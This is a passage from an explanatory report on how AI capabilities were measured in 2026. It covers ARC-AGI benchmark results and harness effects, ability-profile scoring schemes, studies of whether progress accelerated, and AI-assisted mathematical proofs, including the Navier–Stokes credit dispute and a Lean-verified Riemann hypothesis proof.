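| Output, middle row | 2 0 0 | 3 3 3 | 0 2 0 | ? |
| Output, bottom row | 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 3 3 | ? |

The first example fits several rules. Red might spread downwards, or the top row might replace the other rows. The second example rules out the latter, because its top row is empty and its output is not. It also suggests that green spreads to the right. In the third example, green covers red where the two lines cross. The answer to the test is therefore 0 0 2, then 3 3 3, then 0 0 2.

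The tasks assume only ideas that children have by about age four, such as objects, small numbers, and inside and outside. Each task has its own rule, so memorising one rule is little help with the next. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task.

### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 preview

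These tasks were very hard for computers. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. GPT-4o, a leading language model that answered without extended thinking, scored about 5%. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2024 contest reached 53.5% by briefly retraining a model on each task's examples before it answered.

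In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its reasoning model o3. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize later estimated that the six-attempt run cost roughly $200 per task. OpenAI had also trained this version on most of the public practice tasks, so its gain over GPT-4o may not come from thinking alone.

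Later results support extended thinking more strongly. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that models without it still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, and it attributes the first measurable fluid reasoning in language models to thinking.

Chollet called o3's result a real breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but he did not consider o3 AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. He suggested that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

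### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to 90%

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, met that description. It has the same kind of grids, but its rules involve more steps or depend on context. People took about five minutes per task, compared with 30 seconds on the first version. The average person solved 60% of the tasks they tried, and at least two people solved each task. In May 2025, the released version of o3 scored 3.0%.

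By the end of that year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% at $0.81 per task. A harness from the company Poetiq, which had the model check and revise its answers, raised this to 54% but cost $31 per task. The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 contest retrained a small model on artificial puzzles and on each task's own examples, and solved 24% of a separate private set at $0.20 per task. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

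Even before that score, Chollet and colleagues had doubts about what such results meant. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model that thinks for longer, referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. These are the standard colour codes for ARC tasks, but the prompt contained only the numbers and didn't mention ARC, so the model must have learned the codes in training. This shows that its training data included ARC material, which is all over the web, but not that it was trained on millions of imitations. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the material was included deliberately or how much it helped.

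High scores also don't require a general system. Two small networks that couldn't hold a conversation still solved some of the puzzles. One had 7 million parameters and was trained for these puzzles, and it solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. The other, with 76,000 parameters and no training before it saw each task, solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1.

In January 2026, Chollet and his co-authors compared the importance of chain-of-thought reasoning to that of the transformer. But they argued that models, unlike people, reason well only in fields their training covered, and that AI could reliably automate only work whose results can be checked. In their view, machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce revolutionary new ideas were still science fiction.

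### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid tasks with small games. The player sees a screen of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by experimenting what the controls do and how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, 55 of which ARC Prize uses to test companies' models.

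Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed on their first try. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this selection and doesn't mean that a typical person would complete all of them.

The score depends on the number of moves. For each completed level it is:

level score = (moves by the human baseline / moves by the model)², up to a maximum of 115%

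If the human baseline is 10 moves, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so finishing only the first three of five levels at the human pace earns (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. Thinking doesn't count as a move, so a model can think for any length of time without lowering its score.

The baseline was at first the second-best player on each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, and in April the foundation switched to roughly the median player among those who finished a level. Claude Opus 4.6's score doubled from 0.25%, the launch figure in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, to 0.50%. These are the main results on the private games:

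| Tested in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first two scores may be slightly low by comparison. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes a new prompt that explicitly invites models to carry notes from one move to the next. Because of the cost, the foundation did not retest the earlier models. On 28 October, EconoTimes (2026) still gave the September figures for Astra. The models released in November seem to have no public ARC-AGI-3 results yet.

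### Two scores on the same day

Astra scored 62.7% on the private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It shows the model the game and lets it write notes to carry forward, but the model has to select what to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it compresses the earlier part instead of dropping it.

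OpenAI had argued for these features in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's thinking after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each move. With both features turned on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

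Some reports compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but that score came from the private games, which are harder. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% is also unfair. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models used different harnesses, and that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%.

The Standard score measures how well the model plays while managing its own memory through notes. The Provider Adapter score measures how well it plays with OpenAI's memory software. That software contains no information about the games, so the ability to work out their rules still comes from the model. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system with its built-in tools, which favours the Provider Adapter score.

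Results differ when a harness is designed for the games. ARC Prize asked researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on games the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. They reached 99% without changing the models' weights. But they reported the score themselves, used only the public games, and reran games with low scores using a stronger model, keeping the better result. Their result is good evidence that existing models could do far more with the right procedure, though in this case people supplied it.

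Chollet draws a similar line. In March, he argued that a true AGI shouldn't need people to guide it through a particular task. In July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the test but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as the tester reports them and their cost. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons between companies less equal.

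### How much the thinking contributes

Dividing ARC Prize's total costs for Astra by the 55 games gives a cost per game to set beside the scores at each effort setting:

| Effort | Standard score | Cost per game | Provider Adapter score | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
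| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| Max | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |

Going from no thinking to the most thinking added 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only about two with the Provider Adapter, so thinking helped most when the harness preserved little of the model's earlier work. Sol thought less before each move once it could see its earlier reasoning, so under the Standard harness the model probably used some of its thinking to rediscover what it had already worked out.

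On these games, thinking partly made up for missing memory, but memory helped much more. Astra scored 34 points more without thinking with the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. At the "none" setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's advantage at that setting probably came from a fuller record of the game.

More thinking also usually made the games cheaper, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves, and each move means paying for the model to read the record again. Each game still cost hundreds of dollars, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

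The effort setting can't explain most of the rise since March. With thinking set to "none", Astra scored higher than Opus 5 at high effort and far higher than Opus 4.6 at max. The newer models scored higher mostly for some other reason, which could be better training, a larger network or practice on similar games. Part of the rise could still come from reasoning training, because a model may keep what it learned from that training when thinking is turned off.

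The older tests now leave little room for extra thinking to help. Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and max effort. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 2.1 points higher at max effort than at high, a difference of two or three tasks. Long thinking also isn't always necessary. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 thinking tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000 on the same task.

### General skill or practice on similar games

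The main evidence for general skill comes from the private games, which ARC Prize made different from the public ones so that a model can't pass by memorising the examples. With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected the number of moves to still distinguish people from AI after AI could finish the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, which it used to plan.

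Sceptics argue that the models may have practised on similar problems. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and so could have trained it on similar games. The article cites Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 only tied with two other models on Witness, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on this type of game, though it can't show what Anthropic used. These results are only for Opus 5, so they don't show how well Astra would do on Witness.

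Models have also been reaching high scores sooner on each new test. They took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 and 16 months from release to reach 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 within six months. This could mean that models are getting better at learning new things, or that companies now train for a new format as soon as they see it. The scores below 1% in March somewhat favour the second explanation, because models that were already good at grid tasks had almost no success with an unfamiliar format. But those models were also run in a harness that discarded their thinking, and Sol's results show how much that can lower a score.

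Counting moves measures how much experience a player needs within a game, but not how much the player had before it. Chollet's definition requires both, so move counts alone don't settle the question, and only the companies know what their models practised on. People may have played many video games too, so some earlier experience is no reason to dismiss a model's score. But a few hundred hours of play would still be very different from practice on millions of artificial games.

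ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance and says it has met the standard that ARC-AGI-3 set, but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When the foundation launched the test, it warned that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real problems lack. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended invention and of whether AI can improve itself.

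Under Chollet's 2024 criterion, the next step is to look for another kind of task that is easy for people and hard for AI. The first result will be the most informative because no company will have had a chance to train for the format. If leading models start near zero again, much of their success on ARC-AGI-3 was probably specific to that kind of game. If the models' first attempts, with their usual memory features turned on, go about as well as people's, practice on the format could not be the reason.

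## Reasoning within profiles of mental abilities

Even a perfect score on unfamiliar games is evidence about only a few of the abilities people use every day. If general intelligence is defined by breadth, it also matters whether a model can remember what happened last week, follow a film or recognise a voice. Psychologists have long tested people for such a range of abilities, and two groups of AI researchers have adapted the approach to models.

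### A hundred points for ten abilities

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model arranges human abilities in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities such as induction and memory span at the bottom. Nearly all major intelligence tests now draw on this model.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten points for each of their broad abilities among narrower ones. A model usually earns a point by passing a threshold, such as 90% on a set of planning problems. For some abilities they provide only sample tasks and leave the marking to the tester's judgement, so two testers could arrive at different totals. Their own results were:

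| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
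| Total | 27 | 57 | 30 |

Reasoning and mathematics, where extended thinking should help most, account for 13 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4. Vision and hearing account for another ten, because the version of GPT-4 in the comparison could not process images or audio. The two points gained in working memory also come from tasks with images or sounds. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article by members of the same team, lists GPT-5's main improvements as images, audio, a larger context window and mathematics, but omits reasoning, which had the largest single gain.

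The 13 points can't all be credited to thinking. GPT-5 came out more than two years after GPT-4 and also has a different network and training data. The testers ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which the software decides when to use thinking. But thinking may also have helped outside these two abilities. One reading test asks how many times the letter "r" occurs in "raspberry", which is easier for a model that can first spell the word out. Running the same tests on Claude Haiku 5.5 with thinking on and off would isolate the effect of thinking.

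### What the reasoning score contains

Here is how GPT-5 earned its seven points for reasoning. GPT-4 earned none.

| Part | What a model has to do | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Answer 86% of a set of logic questions correctly, the human level | 2 of 2 |
| Induction | Do better than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices | 2 of 4 |
| Theory of mind | Match people on two sets of questions about what others know and believe | 2 of 2 |
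| Planning | Solve 90% of the problems in two sets, one of them Blocks World | 1 of 1 |
| Adaptation | Make fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 of 1 |

These thresholds make the change look more abrupt than it probably was. A model that answered 85% of the logic questions correctly would score zero for deduction, so GPT-4's zero doesn't mean it couldn't reason at all.

Raven's matrices show a grid of shapes with one missing, and the solver has to find the rule that determines the missing shape. A model takes the test once in words and once in pictures. Each time, it gets one point for beating the average person and two for reaching the top tenth. GPT-5's total of two points could mean two in words and none in pictures, or one in each. The first seems more likely, since GPT-5 also scored zero for visual reasoning.

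In the card-sorting test, the hidden rule also changes without warning, and the solver has to find the new one. Hendrycks and colleagues note the similarity to ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's success on those games suggests that a leading model would now earn the point for adaptation, which is only one of the hundred available.

There seem to be no published scores for 2026 models. In August 2026, the project's website showed only Hendrycks and colleagues' results for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 already had 17 of the 20 points for mathematics and reasoning, so full marks in both would raise its total by only three points, to 60%, if its other scores stayed the same. The remaining 40 points depend mostly on memory, the senses and speed. Thinking can even make a model slower, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 often took a long time to answer in its thinking mode.

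### Memory and its substitutes

Long-term memory storage is the most obvious gap. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero in every part of it. Testers give the model something to learn and question it in a new session, because otherwise the original material might still be in its context window. In one test, the model learns an invented cipher and has to use it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Other tests ask it to match voices to names, recall the plot of a 3,000-word story, or keep using the Oxford comma a week after the user asked for it.

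Users often don't notice this gap because a model's other strengths compensate for it, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". A long context window can replace memory as long as everything relevant fits inside it. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces roughly 100,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so a window of a million tokens holds about ten working days of speech. Processing that much text takes a lot of computation, and the model may overlook what matters in it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this approach to fail on work that builds on days or weeks of experience.

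Web search can also hide a model's tendency to invent facts. GPT-5 could look reliable with search turned on, but it earned none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. The testers award those points only if a model makes up fewer than 5% of its answers to a set of factual questions without searching.

Extended thinking doesn't supply the missing memory, because it doesn't carry over to a new session by itself. It might help a model decide what to write down, and saved notes would probably let the model recall a phone number or shopping list two days later. Notes would be much less useful for recognising a voice, because a written description leaves out most of what makes a voice distinctive.

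Researchers disagree about whether such notes should count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues turn off external tools for these tests, and suggest that a real long-term memory might work by continually adjusting some of the model's weights. Burnell and colleagues would judge how well the system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. So the same product could fail one group's memory test and pass the other's.

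Sources also disagree about how hard the problem is. AI Frontiers describes vision and continual learning (learning after training) as the biggest remaining challenges, but tractable ones. *Continual Learning*, a blog essay about the same results, argues that the missing ability makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive. The two scores of zero give the essay some support because they show no trend to extrapolate, but they come from pass-or-fail tests, which can hide partial progress.

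### An average that penalises weak abilities

In an ordinary average, high scores elsewhere can offset a total lack of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that falls when abilities are uneven. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, and that the weakest part often limits a complex system. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, he uses a family of averages:

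AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to the lowest scores. When p is 0, the formula gives the geometric mean, which for ten abilities is the tenth root of the product of their scores.

GPT-5's scores, as percentages of full marks, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. For p = 0.5, the steps are:

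- The square roots are 9.49, 10, 10, 8.37, 6.32, 0, 6.32, 6.32, 7.75 and 5.48.
- They add up to about 70.05, so their average is 7.005.
- Squaring this gives about 49%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%.

At p = 0, the zero for memory makes the product zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces a zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives a geometric mean of about 15%. His final score averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. It is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, for which he uses a slightly higher starting total of 58%.

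The geometric mean shows how differently the two approaches value further progress. In this table, each change adds three points to GPT-5's ordinary average:

| Change to GPT-5's profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 15% |
| Reasoning rises from 70% to 100% | 60% | 16% |
| Memory storage rises from 0% to 30% | 60% | 54% |

If the weakest ability limits a system this much, better reasoning brings a model like GPT-5 hardly any closer to general intelligence until its memory improves.

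The exact numbers are less reliable because they depend heavily on the value that replaces a zero. Using 1% of full marks instead of a millionth raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 15% to 39% and its final score to roughly 36%. A small gain in memory would still raise the score more than perfect reasoning would, but by a much smaller margin.

A model can also score zero by narrowly failing a single test. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within the reasoning score, GPT-5's score drops from 70% to 19%, mostly because of its zero for adaptation. A model that made 15 errors in the card-sorting test would get the same zero as one that made a hundred.

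Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, since there is no reason the two scales should match. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. By Fourati's formula, no model with a zero for memory storage can score above about 38%, so the two measures can agree now only if memory has also improved.

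### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of combining scores by not calculating a total. Their eight basic faculties are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and holding back a habitual response). They add problem solving and social cognition, which each draw on several of the basic faculties.

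In this scheme, reasoning means drawing valid conclusions, whether by deduction, induction, analogy, mathematics or finding the best explanation. Automatic pattern matching usually doesn't count. The scheme puts fluid reasoning under problem solving, and the ability to produce internal thoughts under generation. Extended thinking could plausibly improve four of the ten faculties (reasoning, metacognition, executive functions and problem solving). In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, it mainly affects two of ten abilities. How broad the gain looks therefore depends partly on how researchers classify mental abilities.

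Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with adults, giving both the same instructions and tools. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of people that the system outperforms. A system could beat 99% of people at reasoning and 10% at learning, and its profile would show both numbers. They would measure speed separately because it depends on hardware as well as on thinking.

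Testing whole systems makes some results hard to interpret. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues propose deciding separately for each test which tools to allow.

The paper proposes a way to measure models, but its profiles describe imaginary systems, and no results for real models seem to have appeared yet. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are especially scarce for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and that they are working with academics to build private ones. Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) mentions a $200,000 hackathon for such evaluations. Until there are tests of learning, the profiles can't show whether extended thinking has made models better learners.

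### One factor behind many tests

Researchers can also look for general ability in the statistics of existing tests. When scores on different tests rise and fall together, a single hidden quantity, called a common factor, might explain the pattern. A test's loading is the strength of its connection to the common factor. If the common factor is the only reason two tests correlate, their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

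Take three invented tests, A, B and C. The correlation is 0.72 between A and B, 0.63 between A and C, and 0.56 between B and C. The loading of A is then:

√(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9

The same method gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor explains, which is 81% for A, 64% for B and 49% for C. Three tests are too few to check the idea, because three loadings can usually be chosen to fit three correlations. Ten tests give 45 correlations, and if ten loadings reproduce them all closely, the common factor is a good description.

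Language models show a similar pattern. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported in 2024 that models' abilities on different tests are related, and asked in their title whether this indicates general intelligence or achievement. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac's study and a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues found that many abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

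A common factor may mean something different for language models than for people. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary and shoe size are correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, a set of language models includes small old ones and large new ones, and the large new ones are better at nearly everything. The factor may therefore mostly measure how much computation and data went into each model. Human intelligence tests usually compare people of the same age, which removes the most obvious shared cause.

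A common factor also can't show that every model lacks an ability. If all models score zero on a test of long-term memory, their scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests. A model could therefore have the highest factor score and still have no long-term memory.

In people, tests of fluid reasoning predict performance on other mental tests well. Hendrycks and colleagues say this may not hold for AI, so they give reasoning no more weight than any other ability. The experiments by Sprague and colleagues support this caution, at least for models not trained to think. Scores improved mainly in mathematics and symbolic tasks, whereas a rise in general ability should have improved them on most tests.

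### Faster progress since reasoning models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Among models without reasoning, the record rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus almost a year later. Among reasoning models, it rose from 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The estimates are uncertain by several points, but the difference between the two gains is large.

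Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four measures to test whether progress sped up. Two are the index itself and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The researchers built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a programming test.

To place models on a common scale, they estimated an ability θ for each model, along with a difficulty b and a sharpness a for each question. The chance of a correct answer is:

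P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If a is 1 and the model's ability is one unit higher, its chance rises to 73%. The method lets researchers compare models that answered different questions. But it assumes a single number can describe a model's ability, so it can't show whether that ability is general.

The researchers then fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that matches the past but predicts badly.

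On three of the four measures, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break. The broad conclusions held under four ways of selecting and arranging the data.

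The timing is consistent with extended thinking being the cause, but Epoch AI points out that companies also began using much more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer in the same months. The study can't separate the effects of these changes.

The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on the test's conditions, which allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The study could also have missed a change, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. WeirdML is also a programming test that a computer can mark, so if the exception is real, progress would have sped up on the kinds of programming that companies train for but not on a less familiar kind.

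Epoch AI similarly warns that the other three measures rely mostly on mathematics and programming, which companies have targeted in training, so progress elsewhere may not have accelerated. None of the four measures directly tests whether a model remembers anything from one week to the next.

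## Results in mathematics, AI research and paid work

Most mathematics benchmarks consist of questions that somebody has already answered. During 2026, language models began to prove results that nobody had proved before, which they can't have done by reproducing a solution from their training data.

### More zeros on the line

One of these results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Prime numbers become rarer as one counts higher, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The error in that formula depends on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the complex numbers at which the function equals zero. Some zeros are at the negative even numbers. The hypothesis states that all the others lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2. If this is true, the error stays very small.

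Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of those other zeros are on the line. In August 2026, an unreleased research version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, according to Anthropic. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each did part of the work. They wrote hundreds of Python programs and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. Sumner mostly contributed encouragement, such as "keep going".

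The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. At Anthropic's price of $25 per million for Claude Opus 5, that many output tokens would cost about $775, not counting input tokens.

The subagents also checked the result by searching for counterexamples, looking through 54 papers to see whether someone had already found it, and proving it again from scratch. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the proof, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Another employee worked with Claude to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

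People had already developed most of what the proof uses. It combines a 2000 paper by Bombieri with recent work that extends a 1973 method of Montgomery's so that it no longer assumes the hypothesis is true. The central step uses two averages to show that a mathematical object must be large. By a simple inequality of this kind, if some numbers add up to S and their squares add up to Q, at least S²/Q of the numbers are not zero. For example, if the sum is 10 and the squares add up to 20, at least five of the numbers are not zero. According to Anthropic, the decisive step was Claude's choice to treat the zeros on and off the line together.

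So Claude found a productive way to combine methods specialists had developed. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* pointed out that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a proof, and Anthropic didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to one.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with a quantity such as speed becoming infinite in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown can happen. The company released a written proof and a Lean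 version.

The proof applies an outside force, or forcing, to the fluid. Some earlier work used awkward forces to make fluids behave strangely, but the prize version of the problem requires a smooth force, as Quanta Magazine explains.

OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. A hundred of them started on the Euler equations, a simpler version of the problem without viscosity. They succeeded after about 50 hours, which persuaded the company that the full problem was within reach. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI said the same effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

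That is more than 4,000 times as many tokens as were used to produce the zeta result, or about 13 million per agent. Claude Opus 5.5 can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response, so each agent would need about a hundred responses to write its share. The agents therefore probably relied as much on passing results to one another as on the length of any one chain of thought.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but took part in a personal capacity. They used several language models, including OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster credits the basic approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

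Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* reports that Buckmaster suggested OpenAI had stepped up its effort after hearing about the pair's progress. He asked whether OpenAI's model had access to the drafts the pair had put into Codex, or had trained on them. He says OpenAI didn't answer the question about training, but told him that the model didn't look up user data. He has said he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data. Buckmaster also says OpenAI offered to let him write up the result without Alpöge as an author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denies asking for Alpöge's name to be removed.

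The dispute also affects what the proof shows about the model. Choosing a promising approach can be the hardest part of a problem, so a rumour that specialists were succeeding with one would have been valuable. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's effort began on 1 September, a week before the announcement. The system completed a very hard proof even if people told it which approach to try, but if it found the approach without help, it also did in days what had taken specialists months.

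### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with an internal version of Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no conventional paper.

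A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement that the proof was correct. Mathlib is the library of mathematics that Lean users maintain together. The Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints. It describes four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis.
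- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, including some in other programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The third check is important because a valid Lean proof can still prove something slightly different from what its author intended. The fourth guards against bugs in any one checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker works very differently from a language model. It is a small program that applies fixed rules of logic, so using it to check a model's output isn't circular, and it will reject an argument that is plausible but invalid.

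The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland also verified a more general version, which concerns primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. He found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms and no added assumptions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the proof doesn't cover every wider form of the hypothesis.

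Alpöge's note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, is the main evidence about who supplied which ideas. Alpöge says he had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the search to a similar situation for the real problem. Near the end, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him and made dozens of advances that amazed him.

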